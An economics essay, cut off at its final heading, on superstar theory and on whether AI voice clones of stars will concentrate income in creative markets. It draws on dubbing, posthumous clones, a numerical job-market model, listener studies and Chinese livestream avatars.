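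Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, makes a different criticism, that small differences in quality may not bring large incomes even when joint consumption is possible, because a close rival drives the price down, as in the audiobook example. Perri also shows that stars can appear without joint consumption if the differences in quality are large. In one example, five stars compete with 75 ordinary acts, and each star is five times as good as an ordinary act. Costs rise with output, so no star can serve more than a small part of the market. The stars are 6 percent of the performers and make 25 percent of the sales, but earn 62.5 percent of the revenue.

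Perri chose those numbers to resemble the American concert business, where each extra show takes real effort. In figures he cites from the economist Alan Krueger, the top 5 percent of artists took 62 percent of concert revenue in 1982 and 84 percent in 2003. Krueger argued that the effort of performing a song live had not changed much in that time. He attributed the stars' growing share to a change in pricing, as the link between selling tickets and selling records weakened. So a rising share for stars isn't enough to show that a technology has let them serve more people.

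### Stars who are no better than their rivals

A rival theory, which Adler first published in 1985, explains very large incomes without any difference in talent. People enjoy music or drama more when they know more about it. They build up this knowledge, which economists call consumption capital, by listening to an artist, reading about the artist and talking with other fans. Reading and talking are easier if the artist is popular, so people prefer artists whom others already follow.

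Suppose that many equally talented singers start out together and listeners pick among them at random. By chance, one singer gets a few more listeners than the others. A new listener who wants to talk about a singer with other people is then slightly better off choosing that one, which makes the singer more popular still, so the lead keeps growing. Artists can also pay to get the first lead. Adler mentions writers who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

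In Adler's theory, an equally good rival can't take the star's audience by charging less. If sharing an artist with friends is worth $3 to a listener, a star who charges $2 is a better deal than an equally good unknown who charges nothing. In Rosen's limiting case, that rival would reduce the star's rent to zero. Adler's stars can therefore be popular and rich without being more talented than their rivals.

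Audiences may mistake a star's familiarity for greater talent. To compare two singers fairly, a listener would have to know both equally well, but most people know the star better and conclude that the unknown singer isn't as good. Adler calls the result a hierarchy of "pseudo-talent", which seems to justify the stars' success.

The two theories also differ on what society loses when stars displace other performers. In Rosen's theory the displaced performers are less talented than the stars, but in Adler's they may be just as talented, and they lose the satisfaction of practising their art, which the stars don't gain.

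Glenn MacDonald's 1988 explanation falls between the two. Performers differ in how often they perform well, and audiences find this out only by watching. Those who do badly at first tend to drop out. A performer with good early reviews is a safer choice than a beginner, so more people will come, and they will pay more. Talent matters in this account, as it does in Rosen's, but even a talented newcomer has to start with a small audience and low pay.

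Attempts to decide between talent and luck haven't got very far. Schulze describes work by William Hamlen, who measured the richness of 115 singers' voices and compared it with their record sales from 1955 to 1987. Singers with better voices sold more, but sales rose less than proportionally with quality, the opposite of what Rosen's theory requires. But Schulze says the richness of a voice is a poor measure of talent in popular music.

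Among performers with gold records from 1958 to 1989, Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found a pattern in which half had exactly one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three. This pattern can arise without any differences in talent if customers buy one after another and each is more likely to choose a record that many earlier customers chose, with a small chance of picking something new. But Schulze points out that customers who want the best, have somewhat different tastes and like some variety could produce the same pattern.

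### Television and the pay of entertainers

Because talent is hard to measure, *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) tests Rosen's theory without measuring talent. It examines how entertainers' pay changed when a new technology, local television, suddenly let them reach more people. Local television spread across the United States in the 1940s and early 1950s.

Early television stations had no good way of recording shows or relaying them to other cities, so most filmed live near their own antennas. A new station gave local performers a much larger audience and did little for performers elsewhere. After the videotape recorder appeared in 1956, filming moved to Los Angeles and New York. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets to compare how pay changed in places with and without stations.

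Such a comparison would mislead if stations had opened in places where top pay was about to rise anyway. This is less likely because the government prioritised places by fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 the regulator discovered that its model of signal interference was wrong and stopped issuing licences for about four years, so some places that were next in line got no station. Top entertainers' pay didn't rise in those places, which is good evidence that television caused the rise elsewhere.

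In his December 2021 revision, Koenig finds that a local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were among the best-paid 1 percent of all Americans, from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, while the number of low-paid jobs grew.

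Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in areas that could receive a television signal, including those without a studio, though the data are consistent with a fall of about 1 to 22 percent.

Larger audiences don't always cause these losses. In Koenig's version of the theory, jobs in the middle disappear only if people don't consume much more entertainment when it becomes cheaper, so that stars draw their new viewers away from other performers. Records from more than 4,000 county fairs suggest that this happened. In a February 2021 draft, Koenig reports that spending on the fairs' live shows fell as television arrived, while sales of candy and rides held up.

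The same draft contains several striking figures that need some care:

| Effect of a local station | Draft, February 2021 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Audience of the largest shows | nearly tripled | no figure |
| Revenue of stars' shows | about doubled | no figure |
| Top 1 percent's share of entertainers' income | up about 50% | up 57% |
| Stars' portion of the added revenue | about a fifth | no figure |

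The body of the draft also gives 57 percent, so the 50 percent in its summary was a loose rounding. In the published appendix, Koenig gives a smaller increase, equivalent to about 38 percent, for a stricter comparison between places that had stations and places that narrowly missed out on them. The census didn't record the very highest wages, so these shares rely on an assumption about how top incomes are distributed. The wage at the 99th percentile of local entertainers, a more direct measure, rose by about 20 percent.

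The audience figure measures potential reach. For live shows, Koenig used the capacity of the venue, and for television, the number of households with a set within range of the station, whether or not anyone was watching. By these measures, pay near the top grew far more slowly than a star's potential audience, rising by a fifth while the audience nearly tripled.

The finding that stars received about a fifth of the added revenue is less certain. The draft describes the result as 22 cents of each extra dollar, but it also treats 0.22 as an elasticity, which would mean that 1 percent more revenue raised a star's pay by 0.22 percent. In that case, a star whose pay was initially less than a show's whole revenue would have received less than 22 cents of each extra dollar.

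The draft's claim that superstar effects explain two-thirds of the growth in top entertainers' incomes since 1939 contains a clearer mistake. With the draft's elasticity of pay to audience of 0.17, an audience 200 times as large would multiply pay by about 2.5, not by 34 as the draft states.

Competition between employers made a large difference, according to results in the published appendix. The share of entertainers in the national top 1 percent hardly changed in places with only one station. It rose by about nine percentage points more in places with several, although the margin of error is wide. A station with no local rival had to offer a star only a little more than the stage did, but two stations that wanted the same star had to bid against each other. The larger audience therefore created the extra money, but stars needed rival bidders to get much of it.

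Television mostly extended the careers of people who were already doing well. Koenig traced 59 of the leading television entertainers of 1949 back to the 1940 census. About 60 percent had been in the top tenth of earners before television, and less than 5 percent had been in the bottom tenth. A trade magazine declared in 1948 that "television is going to be made by stars". But there was some room for newcomers, since the other 40 percent had not been in the top tenth, and some performers became famous through television itself.

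One local star was Korla Pandit, an organist in a jewelled turban who pretended to be Indian and had a popular show on a Los Angeles station. He tried to become a national star and failed. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls. Other local stars also lost out. Television had let them reach a whole city, but videotape let shows reach the whole country, and entertainers in places with early stations lost their income advantage.

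Koenig doesn't expect every technology that enlarges audiences to have these effects. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), he said they don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. Reading out the options on a telephone menu probably meets this condition, since any clear voice will do. Comedy doesn't, because two dull comedians can't replace a funny one.

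## How a clone differs from a recording

A record or a broadcast carries one performance to a larger audience, but each new performance still takes the star's time. A clone can generate new performances without the star having to give them. For example, it can narrate a novel in Spanish and an advertisement in Korean.

Recordings and broadcasts let many people share one performance, which in Rosen's terms is joint consumption. Cloning also removes a diseconomy of scale, the effort of performing again. Once effort is no longer the limit, the same difference in talent can bring a larger difference in earnings, so cloning could widen the gap between stars and everyone else, even in markets where recordings widened it long ago. How much it widens the gap depends on which other limits remain.

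| Limit on the star | With recordings | With a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the hall | gone | gone |
| Time to give new performances | remains | mostly gone |
| Language | subtitles or another actor's voice | new languages in the star's own voice |
| Age | old work keeps the younger voice | new work in the younger voice |
| Death | no new work | new work |
| Overexposure | remains | remains, and stars may reach it sooner |
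| Good material | remains | remains |
| The audience's hours | remain | remain |
| Being there in person | remains | remains |

### Time and language

Clones save the most time in speech, because text-to-speech needs no performer. Online video has gone furthest in using it. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how software transcribes what a person says in a video, translates it into sentences of about the same length, and generates speech in the new language. The software then stretches or squeezes each sentence to fit its slot and mixes the result with the original background sound. YouTube opened its auto dubbing to all creators in February 2026, with 27 languages, and turns it on by default for those who are eligible.

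Not all AI dubbing uses voice clones. YouTube's early dubs used stock synthetic voices, and its newer system, which covered eight languages at launch, carries over the speaker's pitch, intonation and energy. Meta's system does clone the creator's voice. YouTube dubs English into 20 languages but most other languages only into English, which favors performers who already work in English. A Korean creator still gains a lot from being dubbed into English, because the English-language market is very large.

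YouTube's own figures suggest that language was a serious barrier. The company said in February 2025 that viewers who chose a dubbed language accounted for more than 40 percent of watch time on videos with dubbed audio. In an earlier two-year pilot, views of the chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled. Rijo notes that nobody has independently audited these numbers. The pilot used soundtracks recorded by people, so it measures the value of translation but gives little evidence of whether viewers care to hear the original voice.

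Big films still use the actors' time. The makers of *Ramayana: Part 1*, an Indian epic shot in Hindi, have reportedly dubbed it into nearly 40 languages (Iqbal, 2026, *Ranbir Kapoor, Sai Pallavi, Yash Starrer Ramayana Dubbed In 40 Languages*). According to the producer, voice actors recorded the English dialogue, and the three leads voiced their own parts. Other performers then supplied lip movements, which an AI tool stitched onto the faces of the actors on screen (CINA Radio, 2026, *Ramayana English trailer*). Some fans complained that the voices sounded synthetic (Palat, 2026, *Ranbir Kapoor's Ramayana English trailer*), but the director later said that real artists had recorded every voice (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Nitesh Tiwari clarifies AI is only used for lip-sync in Ramayana*).

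Amazon is also using AI to match actors' mouths to dubbed dialogue, so far in one series, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026). The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn't Replace Jobs* (2025) presents the film *Watch the Skies*, dubbed the same way, as a case where the technology didn't replace people's jobs.

Dubbing by local actors let film stars reach audiences in other languages long before voice cloning. Replacing the local actor with a clone of the star's voice may therefore bring the film few new viewers. The local actor loses the job, but rival stars lose nothing unless the better dub draws viewers away from their films. Cloned dubbing can thus concentrate voice work in fewer voices without changing the market for films much.

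Translating a song takes more work than translating speech because the new words have to fit the existing melody. Universal Music Group's *Brenda Lee's Iconic "Rockin' Around The Christmas Tree" Released In Spanish* (2024) describes how the producer Aureo Baqueiro rewrote the lyrics in Spanish, keeping their sense and making them rhyme naturally. Leyla Hoyle, a singer born in Chile, sang them while imitating Lee's pitch, breaths and phrasing. SoundLabs trained a model on hours of Lee's isolated vocals and used it to turn Hoyle's voice into Lee's. Baqueiro then mixed the result into the original backing track. The new version took a good deal of other people's time but required no new singing from Lee, who approved the idea and the finished song.

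The Irish group Westlife released a single in Mandarin in July 2024 with a tool that needs only 60 seconds of singing, but the group said it took months to get right, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This AI tech lets users sing in 10 languages*. The Korean singer Lee Hyun, who records as MIDNATT, saved even less time because he sang one track in six languages himself and then had software correct his pronunciation. Newer systems such as SoulX-Singer can work from a written score, so they don't need a guide singer like Hoyle, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough to release under a famous name.

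### Age and death

Lee was 13 when she recorded the original song in 1958, and the Spanish version is in her voice at that age. AI has done something similar for faces. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite the video for "In The Stars", in which AI made the Rolling Stones look young again.

A clone can also do new work after the performer dies. ElevenLabs has cloned the voice of Celia Cruz, the Cuban singer who died in 2003, and earlier recreated the voices of the poet Maya Angelou and the artist Salvador Dalí, according to *Celia Cruz* (Henry Cruz, 2026). Retirement and death have always opened places at the top for younger performers, but some of those places may stay filled if clones of dead stars can take new jobs. These clones also compete with living stars, however, so a larger pool of famous voices could leave each of them with less bargaining power.

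### Overexposure, material, attention and presence

A famous voice is valuable partly because it is rare. An advertiser who pays for a star gets less if the same voice is also selling insurance, dog food and a rival's car. Cloning makes this problem worse. A star who could do only twenty jobs a year had little chance of tiring the public, but a clone can do many more. Celia Cruz's estate has stopped well short of what the technology allows. *Celia Cruz's voice is entering the AI era* (Gardinet, 2026) quotes the estate as saying that it isn't creating new songs and wants future generations to hear her tell her own story.

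A clone also needs good material to perform. Westlife's Mandarin single covered a 2016 hit by the Chinese singer Jason Zhang, and Lee's song had topped the American chart for three weeks the Christmas before its Spanish version came out. If a star's time stops being scarce while good material remains scarce, the owners of songs and scripts are better placed to ask for a larger share of the money.

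The audience's hours don't grow either. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) models what happens when almost anyone can make a digital product at almost no cost. Each additional maker reduces the average attention the others get. If products differ in quality and popular ones attract still more attention, a few makers end up with most of it. The paper is about software, but these assumptions fit entertainment at least as well. If they hold, cheap production alone can make a market more unequal, whether the producers are stars or beginners.

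Finally, people pay to be in the same place as a performer. Westlife played 13 stadium shows and 10 arena shows in China, to more than 300,000 people, in the year before its Mandarin single. The group's partner, Tencent Music, said it hoped AI would bring Westlife "a bit closer" to those fans. If it does, demand for concerts may rise, and so may the price of performers' time on stage, which a clone can't replace.

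### The argument for concentration

The case that cloning will concentrate creative markets in a few stars needs five premises:

1. The star's working time was the limit that held down the star's share of the market.
2. A clone is a close substitute for the star.
3. Buyers prefer the clone to a less famous human.
4. Nobody can clone an equally good rival.
5. The star can charge for the clone's work.

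The first four premises are enough for use to become concentrated. For income to become concentrated, the star must also be able to charge, which is difficult when strangers make the copies. In January 2026 a cover of "Papaoutai", in what seems to be an AI copy of the singer Stromae's voice, entered Spotify's global chart, according to UNN's *AI takes over music charts* (2026). Whether a clone is a good substitute and whether buyers prefer it to a human depend on audiences. The complaints about *Ramayana* suggest that some audiences are hard to please. The premises about time and rivals are easier to examine with numbers.

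### A market with 1,000 jobs

Suppose buyers have 1,000 voice jobs to fill each year. A job is worth $1,200 to the buyer if the star does it, $1,000 if one of ten second-tier performers does it, and $900 if one of ninety others does it. Each performer has time for 20 jobs a year and won't work for less than $500 a job.

The 101 performers could do 2,020 jobs between them, about twice as many as there are. Some of the ninety therefore always have free time, and competition among them lowers their price to $500. A buyer who hires one of them gets $900 of value for $500, a gain of $400. Better performers can charge more as long as the buyer still gains $400, so the second tier charges $600 and the star charges $800.

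The star earns $16,000 from 20 jobs at $800 each. The second tier earns $120,000, and the ninety share $390,000 for the other 780 jobs. The star does 2 percent of the jobs and gets 3 percent of the $526,000 spent.

Now suppose that only the star has a clone, that it is perfect, and that it costs nothing to run. A buyer's best alternative is a second-tier performer who accepts the minimum of $500, which leaves the buyer $500 ahead. The star has to beat that offer, so the star charges just under $700. At that price the clone takes all 1,000 jobs, so the star earns about $700,000 and the other hundred performers have no work. The star could charge nearly $800 and let the second tier keep its 200 jobs, but the remaining 800 jobs would bring in only about $640,000. Buyers also gain, because each is about $500 ahead instead of $400.

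The result is quite different if the clone needs a human to drive it, as Lee's did. If each cloned job takes a session performer who charges $500, the star earns the most by charging just under $800 and leaving 200 jobs to the second tier. After paying the session performers, the star keeps $300 on each of 800 jobs, or about $240,000. The star's voice is on 80 percent of the jobs, but the star gets only about 32 percent of the performers' income. The ninety could fill all 800 session jobs at the same $500, slightly more than the 780 jobs they had before, but they would be performing in the star's voice instead of their own.

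### Whether the star's time was the limit

In this market the star would gladly do a twenty-first job at $800, so time is the constraint. A star who stopped at 20 jobs to avoid overexposure would have no use for a clone that could do a thousand. Celia Cruz's estate comes close to this position, since it allows only a narrow range of work even though the singer's hours can't be the limit.

Time looks like a real limit in commissioned speech, such as audiobooks, advertisements and games, where each job needs its own performance.

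Any streaming subscriber can already play a star's songs all day without taking any of the star's time. Yet the German data don't show a few singers dominating streaming, which suggests that something besides limited time holds stars back, probably listeners' desire for variety.

A clone would still let a singer release more songs, which could bring in more plays. But listeners who play a star's new song may play it instead of one of the star's old ones, so the gain from a hundred extra songs is probably much smaller than a hundred times the gain from one. Westlife also spent months on a single, which suggests that singing takes up a small part of the work of making a record that a star is willing to release.

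In online video, the cost of translation seems to have limited audiences. Jamie Oliver's audience grew without a clone once somebody paid for dubbed recordings. Automatic dubbing makes translation cheap for unknown cooks as well as for stars like him.

Film stars are somewhere in between. The leads in *Ramayana* found time to record their parts in English, but no actor could do the same in 40 languages. A voice clone could dub the other languages, although dubbing actors have been doing that for decades.

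The premise about time is therefore strongest for narration and similar commissions and weakest for songs on streaming services. The streaming figures are still a reason for caution about the example, which assumes that all buyers rank performers in the same order and would happily hire the same voice 1,000 times.

### Whether rivals can have clones too

Cloning technology is not limited to stars, and large companies are signing up whole groups of performers. Universal Music Group (2026) announced a platform with ElevenLabs where fans will make new versions of tracks by participating artists. A star might be the only cloned performer in a field for a while, perhaps because of an early contract, but that advantage is unlikely to last.

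If all 101 performers have perfect, costless clones, the second-tier performers no longer need $500 a job. They will accept anything above zero for their clones' work, which leaves a buyer almost $1,000 ahead. The star can therefore charge only about $200, the difference between the $1,200 the star's work is worth to a buyer and the $1,000 a second-tier performer's is worth. The star's clone still gets every job, but the star earns $200,000 instead of $700,000. The star could earn the other $500,000 only because rivals had to be paid for their time, not because of talent.

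The star's income now depends entirely on that lead. Suppose the star's work is worth $1,020 instead of $1,200, which is $20 more than the second tier's. Without cloning, the star would charge $620 a job and earn $12,400. When everyone has a clone, the star takes all 1,000 jobs at $20 each and earns $20,000. With a lead of less than about $12, the star would earn less than before even though the star's clone did every job in the market, but the star would be spared the effort of doing 20 jobs. With no lead, the price would fall to zero.

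Overexposure would spread the work more widely, but most of the money would still go to the star. In the earlier example, the star had a $200 lead. If every job the clone takes makes the star worth 20 cents less to each buyer, the star does best with 500 jobs at $100 each, for $50,000. The ten second-tier clones can share the other 500 jobs, but because they are equally good, they undercut one another until they earn almost nothing.

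| Case | Star's price | Star's jobs | Star's income | Star's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloning | $800 | 20 | $16,000 | 3% |
| Only the star has a clone | $700 | 1,000 | $700,000 | 100% |
| Everyone has a clone | $200 | 1,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| Everyone has a clone, lead of $20 | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 100% |
| Everyone has a clone, overexposure | $100 | 500 | $50,000 | nearly 100% |

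In the last three rows, the total that performers earn shrinks from $526,000 before cloning to $200,000 or less.

A generic synthetic voice can also compete with a star's clone. If the generic voice is free and worth $900 to buyers, a star with the only clone in the market can charge just $300. For routine narration, this competition may matter more than competition from other people's clones.

A theoretical paper on copyright, *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026), offers one way to think about how large a lead stars have in practice. It treats each creative work as a point in a space of features and examines what an AI system could still generate if one work were missing from its training data. In the simplest version, the system can produce any blend of existing works, meaning any point that lies between them. Blends of the other works can usually replace a missing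 work in the middle, but removing a work at the outer edge makes some outputs impossible.

Liang and Lu prove that if extreme works are exponentially rare (light tails), dependence on any single work eventually vanishes as the number of works grows. If extreme works are more common (heavy tails), some can remain irreplaceable no matter how many others there are.

Voices may follow a similar pattern. A warm, clear narrator sounds like many others, so a rival's clone or a blend of several voices could do the same job, and the narrator's lead would be small. A very odd voice has no close match. We can't tell from stars' huge incomes which case is more common, since in Rosen's theory small differences in talent can produce such incomes. A rival's clone might also sound just as good and still be worth less to buyers because nobody recognises it, as Adler's theory would predict. The premise that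 no equally good rival can have a clone is therefore weak for jobs that need only a pleasant voice, but much stronger where the buyer is paying for a particular person.

The calculations so far assume that buyers agree on who is best. Buyers might instead fall into ten niches of 100 jobs each, such as horror novels, children's books and sports games, with a different leader in each niche who has a $200 lead. If everyone has a clone, each leader takes 100 jobs at $200 and earns $20,000. That is more than the single star made before cloning, but each leader has only a tenth of the work and the money.

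The market is still more concentrated than it was. The ten leaders now do all 1,000 jobs, and the other 91 performers do none. Without clones, the leaders would have had time for only 200. If niches were smaller, more people would find work but each would earn less. With 100 niches of ten jobs, each leader would earn $2,000, less than half the average for the ninety lowest-ranked performers before anyone had a clone.

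## Whether audiences accept a clone in place of the star

In the market with 1,000 jobs, buyers valued the star's clone as highly as the star in person. Real audiences may value it less. They may hear flaws in it, or think less of the work once they learn that software produced it, even if it sounds right. They may also enjoy a famous voice at first but tire of it after hearing it in hundreds of advertisements. Much of the research on these reactions tested AI songs or presenters that were not based on real people, so it gives only indirect evidence about clones of stars.

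### Whether people can hear the difference

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones of 220 ordinary people on 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 83 percent of the time when one clip was a clone from ElevenLabs's instant service, and 11 percent of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

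The other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their average score was 0.65 standard deviations above chance, a medium-sized effect. They also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

Clones of famous voices did worse in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which covered 100 American public figures and had 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person only 59 percent of the time. For two real recordings of one person, made on different occasions, the figure was still only 69 percent. The clones varied a good deal in quality, and for about a quarter of the pairs that included a clone, most listeners heard two different people.

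Although the speakers were famous, listeners failed to name them in 78 percent of trials, so the study is mostly about how people hear voices they don't recognise. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people who know a voice are better at recognising it across recordings, so fans would probably accept more of the real recordings. It is harder to guess whether they would accept more of the clones, because they know what the star should sound like.

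Short clips probably make clones seem more convincing than they would over the hours of an audiobook. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners got better at spotting AI when clips were longer. On the other hand, both teams made their clones from short samples, and fine-tuning on more recordings would probably have improved them. People sometimes judge AI-generated faces more human than photographs of real people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same was true of AI-generated voices and found that it was not.

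The best evidence on whole songs comes from anonymous music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard an AI song and a human song and tried to tell which was which. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired songs at random, but they could tell the difference when the two songs were very similar. A fan who hears a clone of a singer can compare it with the singer's own records, which is closer to the case of similar songs.

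### How people react when they know

An official clone often can't rely on being mistaken for the star. China, for example, has required clear labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026). A clone's commercial success then depends on how people respond to the label.

Experiments with anonymous AI music point to a modest penalty that depends on what researchers ask. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), some of the 178 participants believed they were hearing AI music, some believed they were hearing soundtracks, and the rest had no information. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Without a label, it was 2.89. The AI label therefore did not noticeably reduce liking, and people may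 have given extra credit to music they thought a human had composed. Ratings of emotional intensity hardly differed between the groups.

University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general, 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music. After a minute of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as one labeled "human-made". But even those who enjoyed the AI song were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it. That reluctance may hurt unknown performers more than stars, because the audience for a star's clone is already talking about the star.

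Wu and Holmes (2026) asked people whether they imagined a story while listening to instrumental music. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes their two preregistered studies of 399 Americans. In the first, everyone heard six pieces by human composers, including Beethoven and Debussy, without being told who wrote them. The more strongly listeners suspected that a computer had composed the music, the less likely they were to imagine a story. But people may also be more likely to suspect a computer when music doesn't engage them. Listeners also engaged less deeply with human-made music when it was labeled as AI, which is better evidence that the belief itself affects engagement.

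Not every study finds a penalty. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes an experiment in which 64 students heard eight pop songs made with Suno, four of them labeled as AI. The experiment found no negative effect from the label, though a sample that small could easily miss a slight one.

It is also unclear whether resistance will fade. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a large field experiment with invented characters who promote products on social media. Very realistic characters put people off when a notice disclosed that they were AI. But people who had dealt with such characters before engaged more with the realistic ones than with less human-looking ones. By contrast, Luminate's research found that listeners like AI music less as they hear more of it, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming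 platforms* (2026).

Two studies give more direct evidence about celebrity clones. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on customer service by digital figures. People found a figure that looked like a celebrity more capable, more benevolent and more trustworthy, even though it performed no better. They also reacted less badly to its mistakes. It made no difference whether an AI or a human controlled the figure. In *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026), clones of celebrities recommended products more effectively than realistic figures of nobody in particular, mainly because people trusted them emotionally. Clones of experts also gained from trust in their judgment.

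These results are encouraging for anyone selling a star's clone, but both studies compared the clone with other digital figures. They therefore show that fame still matters somewhat when every option is artificial, not that people would choose the clone over a less famous human or value it as much as the star.

People are warier when asked directly. In a survey of 4,000 consumers in Britain and the United States by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy (2025), 57 percent said that creators' digital twins erode trust in their content. Only 28 percent of creators agreed, according to Agility PR's *New Billion Dollar Boy research reveals creators both curious and concerned*. Given the Dayton result, some of the consumers who said this might still watch.

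### Cloned hosts in China

Livestream shopping is a harder test because it shows whether viewers will buy from a clone. On 15 June 2025, clones of Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known livestream hosts, and of his co-host sold goods on Baidu's shopping platform. It was the first time a clone had replaced a top Chinese influencer for a whole broadcast, according to TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025). Luo himself had debuted on the platform a month earlier, which allows a rough comparison. The figures for his debut come from a newsletter by HKUST (2025), and the lengths of both shows come from a CNBC report reposted by ElectroVagrant, a forum user.

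| | Luo in person, May | Luo's clone, June |
|---|---|---|
| Length | just over 4 hours | well over 6 hours |
| Views | 10.75 million | over 13 million |
| Sales | over 50 million yuan | over 55 million yuan |
| Sales per hour | about 12 million yuan | about 9 million yuan at most |

Luo's clone sold about a quarter less per hour than he did, although headlines said it had outsold him. Even the hourly comparison is shaky, because the clone appeared during the June shopping festival, when people buy more, and had the appeal of a novelty. But sales may also slacken in the fifth and sixth hours of a broadcast, whoever is hosting. Still, 9 million yuan an hour is a very good result for Luo, who did not have to be there.

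钛媒体's *百度一镜奇袭AI短剧*, a contributed article on a Chinese technology site, is more favorable. It reports that the clone's show had 230 percent more buyers and 150 percent more orders than the human's. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the sales figures, because two and a half times as many orders for only about 10 percent more money would make the average order less than half the size. The clone may have sold cheaper goods, or the comparison may be with a different show.

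According to the same article, few viewers realised they were watching a clone. If that is right, many buyers thought the clone was Luo, so the sales are little evidence of how people behave when they know.

The technology then spread far beyond stars. DoNews' *百度数字人，终于“成年”了* (2026) reports that Baidu opened it to other businesses in late 2025 and made it a separate unit in June 2026. By then the service had more than 100,000 customers, very few of whom can have been celebrities. JD.com, a rival shopping platform, made its AI hosts free to merchants and said they cut the cost of running a livestream by 80 to 90 percent. Shops evidently don't need a famous face to sell printers. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* describes an artificial saleswoman who promotes Brother printers at all hours, even when nobody is watching.

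Some platforms and viewers have resisted clones. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has banned livestreams that are entirely AI-generated and requires hosts to disclose digital stand-ins. AsiaOne reports a backlash against influencers who admitted that clones had been appearing in their place. Li Jiaqi, who has more than 100 million followers, told Reuters that a clone is "always yesterday's version of me". He still sees a use for one in keeping viewers company while he sleeps.

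The company that Luo's first livestream made famous in 2020 now uses over a hundred hosts across more than 80 channels instead of cloning its stars. It sold more than 16 billion yuan of goods in 2025. In *去年GMV超160亿，交个朋友李亮* (2026), an interview with the Chinese business outlet 时代财经, the company's chief executive, Li Liang, predicts that AI will take over much of the back office within five years but won't replace the hosts. He has an interest in saying so because the company has over a hundred hosts under contract.

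The interview also mentions a platform's limit on stars' audiences. In late 2020, Douyin reportedly decided to send 60 percent of its traffic to merchants' own channels and 30 percent to specialist hosts, leaving 10 percent for the biggest names. A star's clone can broadcast all night, but under a rule like that it would gain few extra viewers.

### Celebrity voices in assistants and audiobooks

Official celebrity clones have a mixed record outside shopping. Amazon began selling a synthetic version of the actor Samuel L. Jackson's voice for its assistant Alexa in 2019 and dropped it in 2023. Meta launched chatbots with the faces of Kendall Jenner, Snoop Dogg and other celebrities in 2023 and withdrew them within a year. Neither withdrawal proves that people disliked the clones, because a company might end a product when the star's fee or the running costs are too high. Meta's chatbots also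 had different names and personalities from the stars (Jenner's was called Billie), so they were a poor test of whether people want the star.

Suppliers are still offering clones of stars' voices. Far Out's *What will happen to movie stardom in an age of AI licensing?* reports that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have licensed their voices to ElevenLabs, which also has the rights to Judy Garland's and John Wayne's. McConaughey planned to use his clone for a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter. He probably wouldn't have recorded that edition himself, so the clone is worth having if it's better than no Spanish edition or one in a stranger's voice, even if it doesn't match a performance by him.

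Other clones offer something that no star could. 李 (2026), in *当数字人有了“活人感”*, describes an interactive clone of the former footballer Fan Zhiyi that Baidu and Coca-Cola ran during the 2026 World Cup. The clone chatted and argued with fans about the matches, and the real Fan couldn't have talked with all of them at once. It makes little sense to ask whether the clone was as good as Fan in person, because the fans were never going to get to talk to him.

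### Whether heavy use wears out the appeal

Far Out argues that overexposure would hurt stars, citing those who died young. It says audiences still adore Marilyn Monroe and James Dean partly because their careers were so short, and might feel differently if both started endorsing phones. The argument is plausible, but Far Out offers no data for it.

Research on ordinary endorsements gives it some support. In an experiment published in 1994, Carolyn Tripp, Thomas Jensen and Les Carlson found that people rated a celebrity as less credible and less likeable when he or she endorsed several products. The stars in that study endorsed only a handful of products, far fewer than a clone could. The result also may not carry over to narration, because listeners who dislike an actor for seeming to say anything for money may still be happy to hear that actor read twenty novels.

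Luo's broadcast can't settle the matter, since it was the clone's first. Sales on its fiftieth would be more informative.

Stars don't fully control how often people hear them. TechRadar's *Your K-Pop favorites may be illicit AI voice clones* cites an early count of 1.63 million AI covers on YouTube, with more than 17.3 million views for those in the voices of the Korean group Blackpink. The group's own videos have billions of views, so copies on that scale probably did little to tire its fans. A newer singer has fewer views of her own to outweigh the copies. In March 2026, the singer SZA complained about hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean when Dean had only just broken through.

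### A clone that buyers value less than the star

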